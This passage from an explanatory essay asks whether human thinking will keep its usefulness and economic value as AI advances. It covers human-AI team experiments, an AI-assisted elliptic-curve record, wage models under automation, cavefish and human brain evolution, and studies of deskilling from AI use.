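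These finalists' draws suggest that whatever a person adds is now too little to change a result, though they don't compare a team with a program playing alone, because all the finalists have access to similar programs. Chess is unusual because nearly perfect play by both sides seems to end in a draw, which limits how much anyone can add. There is no similar limit on how good a business plan or a medical treatment can be.

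### What happened in 106 experiments

Researchers have run many experiments outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Each result is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.

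| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

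AI usually improved people's work, but when the AI's work was already better than theirs, people usually made it worse. The results for creative tasks are more encouraging, but there were only 34 of them, and the true average effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people might supply the idea for a picture or document while AI fills in the routine parts.

In one set of experiments, people improved on a program's accuracy in one task but fell short of it in another. In both tasks, the program alone was right 73% of the time, and people saw its answer before giving their own. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and with the program they reached 90%. But people alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and with the program they reached 69%, still below the program's 73%.

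The people judging the reviews could in principle have done much better. If their errors were independent of the program's, at least one of them, person or program, was right in 1 − 0.27 × 0.45 ≈ 88% of cases. But people apparently couldn't tell when the program was right and when they were. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine with it. If so, people become worse at supervising machines as machines overtake them. Showing people how confident the program was, or an explanation of its answer, didn't help.

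The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, and nearly all the studies predate today's models. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so AI probably now outperforms people at many tasks where it used to do worse. If the old pattern still holds, adding a person would now reduce quality in more tasks than before.

However, in over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the results mainly show what happens when the weaker judge decides. In three experiments, researchers instead assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect was positive (+0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

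### Pooling diagnoses

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the professionals and the AI systems made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out.

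A group can benefit from a less accurate member even when nobody knows who is right in a particular case. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis, a machine that is right 90% of the time, and two doctors who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 92.8%

of cases, where 0.96 is the chance that at least one doctor is right and 0.64 the chance that both are. If the machine's accuracy rises to 95%, the vote falls behind it, at 94.4%. Adding two more doctors raises the vote to 96.5%, ahead of the machine again.

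So a large enough group of weaker judges can improve on a strong one, provided they don't share its mistakes. In principle, then, people can still help, but few hospitals could pay four doctors to gain a point and a half of accuracy on a routine case. The result also comes from pooling answers to written cases, so it doesn't imply that one doctor who can overrule a model will do better than the model alone. The experiments with fake reviews are a reason to worry that the doctor won't.

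### Elliptic curves and research backlogs

In research, people and AI models often split the work on a problem over weeks, which makes it harder to tell what each contributed. One example is the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how many independent families of solutions it has in fractions and whole numbers. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, and mathematicians don't know whether the rank has a limit, according to Quanta Magazine.

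In 2006, Noam Elkies set a record by finding an elliptic curve with 28 independent solutions. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one with at least 29 in 2024. They searched a family of curves already known to have 17 independent solutions, taken from the same geometric surface as the 2006 record, and found one curve with 12 more.

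In August 2026 the record rank for an elliptic curve over Q rose to at least 30 and then 31. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits both curves to Anthropic's Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Claude took days, according to Bischoff's *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (2026). But Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li hold the current record of at least 32, according to Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI assisted the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32, and that those searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

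Epoch AI posed the problem hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it, but an old human idea, Elkies's technique, was enough. His technique was a huge contribution, but machines can now use it without him. The curve of rank 32 is better evidence that people still help, because a team of mathematicians assisted by AI beat a record credited mainly to an AI. But this is only one case, and a machine working alone might have found the same curve soon afterwards.

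Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The researchers said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the researchers spend part of the saved time checking the AI's work. Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not be very good at yet.

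The researchers estimated these hours themselves, and saving time doesn't necessarily improve the results. The backlog is more informative because it suggests that ideas have become easy to produce but are still hard to test. People therefore still matter to the result, but partly because laboratories need manual work and equipment, neither of which is a contribution of human thought.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. They typically brought their own idea when they wanted to develop a specific research question, but often asked ChatGPT to propose directions when exploring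 what to study next.

### Do people leave the team or change jobs within it?

One way to read the chess record is that teamwork between people and machines is a passing stage in every field. The machine needs help at first, then people and machines together outperform either alone, and finally the person has nothing to add. Cowen predicted in 2013 that people who help computers read medical scans might add real value for years and then quite suddenly add none.

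Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to change jobs within the team instead. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation keeps getting cheaper as computing and accumulated knowledge grow, but verification depends on human time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. They point out that chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds. A plan that an AI agent carries out over months is much harder to judge.

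Catalini and colleagues expect people to decide what they want, have the machine do the work, then check the result and take responsibility for it, but they don't think this arrangement is stable. Automating junior work removes the practice that turns beginners into experts, and today's experts write down what they know in a form that can train their replacements. Companies are also tempted to skip the checking when it is expensive. Using AI to check AI can give false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

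Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an expert's review costs $100, catches 60% of mistakes and never spoils a right answer, and each mistake would cost $10,000. Reviewing pays only if the machine errs in more than

100 / (0.6 × 10,000) ≈ 1.7%

of jobs, or about one in 60. If a mistake would cost $1 million, it pays down to one in 6,000. So as machines become more reliable, people should check fewer ordinary results and concentrate on the ones where an error would be very costly.

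Machines can take over checking too. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof written in Lean follows, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement being proved, such as a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, matches what mathematicians mean by it. In chess, people moved from calculating to strategy and then to choosing between programs, until a program took over that job as well. Chess therefore supports both accounts for a while, since people did change jobs within the team before there were none left for them.

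Most work differs from chess in two ways that favour people. First, the rules of chess fix the goal, but in most work someone has to choose it. An architect's client has to say what kind of house they want, and may not know until they see some drawings. Second, a chess program has the whole board position, but a model that gives business advice may not have been given the fact that two of the managers refuse to work together. A person with such information can correct the errors that a much more capable machine makes without it.

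Teamwork is therefore most likely to be temporary where the goal is fixed and the machine has all the relevant information. It could end much sooner than in chess, where teams kept some advantage for more than fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory. In ARC Prize's puzzle games, AI systems went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores in eight months, which left little time for people to be useful partners. Architects and managers will probably keep improving the result for longer, but they will lose part of their advantage as they put more of what they know into documents, recordings and databases that machines can read.

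## Would human thinking keep its economic value?

A person who can't improve on a machine's work may still have a job, because the machine may be more useful on other work. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up the least by doing it, even if another producer is better at every task. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries, and economists now apply it to people and AI.

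### Why the weaker worker still gets work

Suppose a machine is better than a person at both designing circuits and translating documents:

| | Designs per hour | Pages translated per hour | Designs given up per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

A company has one hour of machine time and needs 50 pages translated. If the machine translates them, it has half an hour left, enough for 50 designs. If a person translates them, which takes five hours, the machine can produce 100 designs. Each hour of human translation therefore adds ten designs, although the person could produce only one design an hour directly.

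In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because an hour of making deals is worth more than an hour of typing. His time is scarce because there is only one of him. Smith argues that computing power is also scarce, since there is only so much of it at any moment, and that people don't need any of it to think.

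### Work at what wage?

Comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets most of the gains.

In the translation example, an hour of human work saves a tenth of an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $2,000 an hour, the company will pay a translator up to $200 an hour. If machine time costs $20 an hour, it will pay at most $2. The translator's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases.

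AI could realistically push pay for human thinking below a dollar an hour. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching it takes about $11,400 of average chips, or 26 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. Electricity adds about 34 cents an hour. A program that could do a person's thinking on that hardware would therefore cap pay for that thinking at about 60 cents an hour. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cap would be about $60 an hour. No such program exists yet, and AI can still cost far more than people, as it did in ARC Prize's puzzle games.

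Smith expects computing to stay expensive because a society with better AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for computing. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. In his example, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the appointment. It therefore makes sense to use the computing for engineering and have the doctor see the patient.

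The doctor's pay depends on that $2,000. Suppose the patient needs one appointment and the computing costs c dollars. The patient does better with the human doctor only if

200 − fee > 1,000 − c, or fee < c − 800.

When c is $2,000, the doctor can charge the full $200. When c is $900, the doctor can charge only $100, and when it is $800 or less, nothing. The translator's fee never falls to zero, because ten pages from a person are as good as ten from a machine, whereas five mediocre diagnoses don't add up to an excellent one. The doctor's case supports the complaint in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theorem relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough.

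When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he thinks good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed. They depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. The cost of chip factories, which doubles every four years, may be such a limit. The supply of energy and land is not, because people need them too. AI's owners could bid up their price until ordinary people can't afford food. Smith therefore favours laws that limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

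Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes that danger as his main argument. He starts from a standard equation for output,

Y = A LᵃKᵇ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds, aA Lᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Machines that can do any human job count as labour. If land and energy also matter and nobody can make more of them, a and b add up to less than 1.

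With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, wages fall by 94% if machines multiply the labour supply by 1,000 and capital stays the same (1,000^−0.4 ≈ 0.06). If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages only halve (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5), and doubling A would restore them. That is a modest improvement for an economy with a thousand times as many workers, some of them researchers. Barnett therefore thinks that better technology could hold wages up for many years.

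He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. Once progress slows, more machines mean lower wages. When human workers can't afford to eat, their numbers fall and wages recover, but machines that use less energy than a person can keep working at wages on which people would starve.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year estimate depends on machines multiplying faster than the factories and railways they work with, which is plausible but hard to put a probability on. The physical limits on technology are too distant to support that estimate.

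### What happened to the horses

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). Railways replaced the stagecoach in that time, but farms and growing cities needed more horses than ever. Then tractors and cars replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Smith notes that horses always kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but city land and the time people spent caring for horses had become more valuable in other uses.

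The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people would lose their place in production, as horses had. He has been wrong so far. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that US unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak and that median real wages have not fallen. But horses also did well for eighty years of rapid technological progress before their numbers collapsed, so this record is only weakly reassuring.

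Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses*, reply that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Alaskans, for example, voted two to one to set up a fund from the state's oil revenue, and the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Leontief had seen the political point himself, joking that if horses could vote, they might have won "the necessary appropriation from Congress" (quoted in *Jobs threatened by machines*, 2016).

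These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses, though the poorer half of the population owns very little capital. But they concern people's income, not the value of their thinking, since someone could live comfortably on a dividend from robots without having any skill anyone would pay for.

Unlike horses, people are also customers, but that helps keep them employed only if customers want a person to do the work. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century without increasing demand for horses, because passengers didn't care what pulled them.

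### Is there a hardest human task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a threshold, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. Doing more of one task hardly makes up for doing less of another.

With the values they use in their simulations, output is

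Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L),

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. This holds until Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks and there is 4.6 times as much capital as labour. The equation then gives these wages, with the starting wage as 100:

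| Tasks machines can do | Wage with starting capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 75% | 65 | 399 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, while investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When machines can do 90% of tasks, wages may be a third of their starting level or nearly five times that level, depending on how much capital there is. Once machines can do every task, more capital no longer raises wages.

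Much depends on whether human tasks have an upper limit of complexity. If they don't, some work always remains, and wages depend on how fast machines take over tasks. With the same values, wages rise forever as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages rise fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At 1%, wages rise 2% a year, much as they did in the past century.

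If there is an upper limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh point out that a brain's computing power is finite, which is a strong reason to expect such a limit. The version with no limit is therefore at best a good approximation while automation is slow.

Wages can also collapse before full automation. In a simulation where machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the takeover is complete, while economic growth settles at 18% a year. In a five-year version, the collapse comes after about three years. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse at first but start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Wages do worse if the simulation includes a scarce resource such as minerals. They then peak after about ten years,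 even if automation is slow and there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be.

### The value of being a bottleneck

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that whatever is essential and hard to improve may hold back growth, however good machines get at everything else. In an extreme example from Korinek and Suh's equation, machines can do 90% of tasks and capital is unlimited, but output can't exceed 23 times its starting level, and nearly all the income goes to the people who do the remaining 10%.

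This is the best economic argument for optimism about wages, but it doesn't necessarily show that thinking will keep its value. If software improves faster than robots, the last tenth may consist mostly of tasks like wiring houses and lifting patients. Office workers would then have to compete for jobs that pay for physical work.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens when machines can also do bottleneck work, which is work that growth requires, such as producing energy and food or doing science. He distinguishes this from supplementary work, which growth doesn't require, such as crafts, hospitality, court work and academic economics. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace every kind of human work, including physical and social work, and that the world's computing grows without limit.

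Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that machines would do some of the bottleneck work and people the rest. Restrepo explains why this can't last. Computing keeps growing but the number of people doesn't, so the human part would fall further and further behind. Machines therefore end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. After that, a person is worth only the computing they save:

wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker.

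As with the translator, a worker's wage can't rise above the cost of the computing that could replace them. In the model, the price of computing settles at a fixed level because computing produces nearly everything, so wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. People may keep supplementary work to themselves, but only where they earn less than the replacement computing would cost.

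Labour's share of all income can't exceed

H / (Q + H),

where H is the computing needed to replace everyone and Q is the computing that exists. Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power for H. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person and recent growth rates, Q equals H in 2032, when the limit would be 50%. Ten more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would bring it down to about 0.01%. Growth that fast is unlikely to last so long, and the formula applies only once machines can do all the bottleneck work, but slower growth leads to the same place.

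Restrepo's one reassuring finding is that average wages end up higher than before AI. If they didn't, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But he acknowledges that the zone would have to compete with data centres for land and energy.

Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy where people work without computing or any other capital. Workers today earn much more than that because they have machines to work with. In Korinek and Suh's equation, people with no capital would earn exactly the collapsed wage of 36, so Restrepo's result is compatible with a pay cut of nearly two-thirds.

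### Paying for a person

The ceiling on wages doesn't apply where customers want a human being. People go to a school play, for example, to see children they know. Albrecht describes experiments by the economist Alex Imas in which people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others couldn't buy it. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%.

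That suggests people see human work as scarcer, but not that they will buy enough of it to keep everyone employed. History is more encouraging, because people spend more on services as countries grow richer. Higher incomes, rather than changes in price, account for more than three quarters of that shift, according to research that Albrecht cites.

Albrecht also calculates a lower limit. If AI took over 85% of the economy, and at least 30% of spending on the rest went to human labour, labour's share of income would be at least

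0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%.

Korinek and Suh start with labor's share of output at 66%. For people's total pay to stay the same as that share falls, the economy would have to grow nearly 15-fold, which takes 16 years at 18% annual growth but about 136 years at 2%.

The economist Philip Trammell, whose argument Albrecht summarises, doubts that people will keep spending so much on human work. He argues that AI will keep inventing new things to buy, and that going to a concert will mean giving up an evening of some superior AI entertainment. Original Coca-Cola's share of the US soda market has similarly fallen from half to less than a fifth, mostly because there are so many other drinks to choose from. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for fun, but far fewer than they used to.

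Restrepo doubts that the human touch matters as much as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human. Many people probably would, at least at first, but fewer might insist on a human doctor to diagnose a sick child. The preference for humans seems most likely to last in activities that people value because a human is involved, such as sport, friendship or live music.

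Law and trust can reserve other jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call work that society keeps for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Catalini and colleagues expect pay to shift towards people who accept liability for what machines do. These jobs may protect salaries more than thinking, since a judge could still be paid for signing whatever a machine drafted.

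### Jobs and pay so far

AI's measured effects on employment are mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites one study that found only small effects on earnings and working hours in the first years of chatbots, although workers adopted them quickly. It cites another that found AI adoption reduced employment in local areas of the United States.

Albrecht finds hope in the industries that use the most software, where 67% of value added goes to workers, compared with 55% in the industries that use the least. Official projections also show the number of US software developers growing by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034. But the comparison comes from a time when people had to write the software, and the projection is hard to reconcile with AI that can finish a week's programming. In the US information and communication industries, output has already been rising while employment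 has been falling.

Wages have not collapsed across the economy, but this is weak evidence about which model is right, because wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation. Occupations where AI is already strongest may provide better evidence. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay for any work whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of computing, however prestigious or difficult the work is. Formal proofs are among the easiest results to check, so mathematicians' pay may be an early test of this prediction, although universities also pay them to teach.

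## Would human intelligence wither from disuse, like a vestigial organ?

If employers stop paying for human thinking, people will have less reason to practise it. A common fear is that human intelligence would then waste away, like the eyes of cave animals. A trait is vestigial if it has lost most or all of its original function but persists in a reduced form. Something similar could happen to human intelligence if evolution changed the genes that build the brain, or if people lost skills within their own lives through disuse. Evolution is much too slow to have an effect before machines do. Skills can fade much faster, but the evidence that AI makes them fade is mixed, and a lot depends on how people use AI.

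### How cavefish lost their eyes

Some populations of a small Mexican river fish ended up in caves, where their descendants lost their eyes, while their relatives at the surface can still see. Darwin attributed such losses to disuse. But disuse alone doesn't change the genes an animal passes on, so biologists have looked for other causes.

One is mutation. Fish with damaged eye genes normally leave fewer offspring, which keeps the damage rare. In the dark they do as well as any other fish, so the damage builds up. Suppose that each generation, new mutations disable one in 100,000 working copies of an eye gene. The share of copies still working after n generations is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to a half after

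ln 2 / 0.00001 ≈ 69,000 generations.

That is 69,000 years for a fish that breeds at age one, but two million years for people, at 29 years per generation. This is only an average, since chance can spread a broken gene much sooner in a small population.

Another possible cause of an organ's loss is the energy it uses. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) studied fish that still have eyes and found that vision used 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram fish and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish. Where food is scarce, a young fish without eyes would have an advantage.

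It isn't clear that food is scarce, though. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few researchers have checked, and that one of the most experienced observers of these fish doubted it. Some electric fish living in a cave have also lost their eyes, although producing electric fields can take up to a quarter of an electric fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that these cave fish have enough to eat, which makes mutation the likelier explanation for their eye loss.

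Cavefish have also evolved more taste buds and larger brain regions for smell than their surface relatives. *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* suggests that such gains may have come at the expense of features useful at the surface. The eyes may therefore have shrunk partly because senses more useful in the dark were expanding.

Domesticated animals are a closer comparison to people. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva et al., 2023) lists cows, horses, llamas, pigs, rats and guinea pigs among the mammals whose brains have become smaller in the last 10,000 years. Disuse is one possible cause, since farm animals don't have to find food or escape predators. But farmers also bred from the tamest animals, and smaller brains may be a side effect of tameness.

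Vestigial organs can also last a long time or gain new functions. Whales still have small pelvic bones tens of millions of years after their ancestors stopped walking, and the bones now anchor muscles used in mating. In 2007, William Parker and colleagues at Duke University argued that the human appendix, long the standard example of a useless leftover, shelters helpful bacteria that can repopulate the gut after an illness.

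### Is the brain too expensive to keep?

The brain seems a good candidate for this kind of saving. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*. But for most people today that energy is easy to get. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day, roughly the amount in 115 grams of dry rice. A slightly smaller brain would save a few grams of rice a day, which wouldn't help people who already have enough to eat raise more children.

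Mutations could still build up if intelligence stopped affecting how many children people had. Intelligence depends on a great many genes, so some damage would appear long before any particular gene was likely to fail. But the damage would still take a very large number of generations to build up, and machines would have to remove almost every advantage of a working mind, including in finding a partner, avoiding accidents and bringing up children. AI that did all office work would leave most of those advantages in place.

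### Did civilisation already shrink the brain?

Some anthropologists think something like this has happened once before. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 skull measurements covering the last ten million years and looked for dates when the trend in brain size changed. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago, and turned into shrinkage only about 3,000 years ago.

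"When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?" suggests that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored outside their heads and on group decisions, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. It compares these societies to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant can. If this is right, it would be the closest thing to a precedent for AI, because an outside substitute for thinking would already have shrunk the human brain.

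Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, object that the skulls are spread very unevenly over time. More than half (578) date from the last 100 years, and only 23 date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the shrinkage supposedly happened. When they averaged the skulls within each century, so that the recent ones couldn't dominate, the shrinkage disappeared. They conclude that the human brain has stayed about the same size for 300,000 years. They also note that 165 of the recent skulls come from Australian hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is not the one supposed to have shrunk the brain.

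DeSilva and colleagues replied that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled period as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. In their revised data, people who lived between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago had an average brain volume of 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,304 for recent people. Other modern collections have higher averages, but the drop is still at least 100 cubic centimetres, of which smaller bodies would explain only about 22.

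The shrinkage is fairly well supported, because researchers have reported it in many collections over nearly ninety years. The evidence for dating it to 3,000 years ago is much weaker. Comparing Ice Age skulls with modern ones can't show when the change happened, and even with the dozen or so skulls that DeSilva and colleagues added, there are few from the period that matters. The explanation depends on the date, so it is weak too. Villmoare also told Discover, in *Has there been a decrease in brain size among modern humans*, that complex societies should demand more thinking, since people face more rivals for mates and more complicated alliances.

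A smaller brain also isn't necessarily less able. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that brains shrank by about 10% over the same 10,000 years in which people developed most of their technology.

### How fast do the genes change?

The best measurement of recent genetic change comes from Iceland. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, gave each of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 a genetic score, which adds up hundreds of thousands of genetic variants according to how strongly each one goes with more years of education. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and the average woman had 2.84. Since a mother passes on half of her genes, women lowered the next generation's average score by

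0.5 × 0.084 / 2.84 ≈ 0.015 standard deviations.

Women had their children at an average age of 27.5, so this is about 0.005 standard deviations per decade. Men contributed about 0.003. People with high scores also had children later, which slows the spread of their genes and brings the total decline to about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

The decline is tiny in IQ terms. One standard deviation of the score corresponds to 3.8 IQ points, so the measured drop is 0.038 points per decade. However, the score explains only 3.74% of the differences in people's education, and Kong and colleagues assume that all the relevant genes together would explain about 30%. Including them all would multiply both the score's decline and its effect on IQ by √(30/3.74) ≈ 2.8, which raises the estimate about eightfold, to 0.30 points per decade. A loss of 15 points would take 500 years at that rate and nearly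 4,000 at the measured rate.

IQ scores rose by 3.0 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the larger estimate of the genetic decline. Most researchers attribute the rise to changes in people's social and technological surroundings.

Disuse doesn't explain the Icelandic decline either. The decline began long before AI, and it depends on who has children young. Women's scores are unrelated to how many children they have from age 22 on. The pattern also differs between countries and between the sexes. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, education has had opposite effects on how many children men and women have in Estonia and several Nordic populations.

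Over a longer period, the trend ran upwards. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 ancient people in Europe and the Near East. Over 10,000 years, the genetic predictor of years of schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations and that of intelligence test scores by 0.74. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. They found no trend in the genetic predictor of brain volume. A decline at Iceland's rate would undo the rise in the schooling predictor in about 630 years, though the two studies use different scores. It is also unclear which traits evolution favoured, because the predictors are based on data from modern societies and hardly anyone went to school for most of those 10,000 years.

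Genetic change is extremely slow compared with progress in computing. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will double about 17 times in a 29-year human generation, a roughly 130,000-fold increase. Over the same period, the larger Icelandic estimate implies a loss of less than one IQ point. Even if chips improve far more slowly, genetic change won't determine when machines overtake people, unless people start changing their genes on purpose.

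AI could influence evolution only by changing who has children and how many, for example if people with AI companions stopped looking for partners. In *Smaller brains?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considers how AI might change people over many generations. In a paper published the same year, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, he concludes that AI's effects on human genes will probably be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives, happiness and culture, as SciTechDaily reports.

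### What people lose when they stop practising

A skill can fade within one lifetime without any genetic change. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 Polish doctors did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the clinics.

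A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
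|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 earlier examinations | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they learned nothing measurable from it. As a group, they still did better after the AI was gone than before they had it, mostly because some of those who found the fewest growths did few of the later examinations. Once Pedersen and colleagues allow for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappears.

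This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a real fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a loss of skill at spotting them. That matters because AI helped mainly with small growths in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes.

Experiments on writing and programming mostly measure failure to learn, which is different from losing a skill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no help. The chatbot users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, but a brain that does less work during a task is not necessarily less able afterwards. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users couldn't correctly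 quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Not having written the sentences themselves is a much more likely explanation than the damage newspapers inferred.

The programming evidence is better because it includes a test without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The assistant didn't save them a significant amount of time either. However, people who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than people who had it write the code. They chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious.

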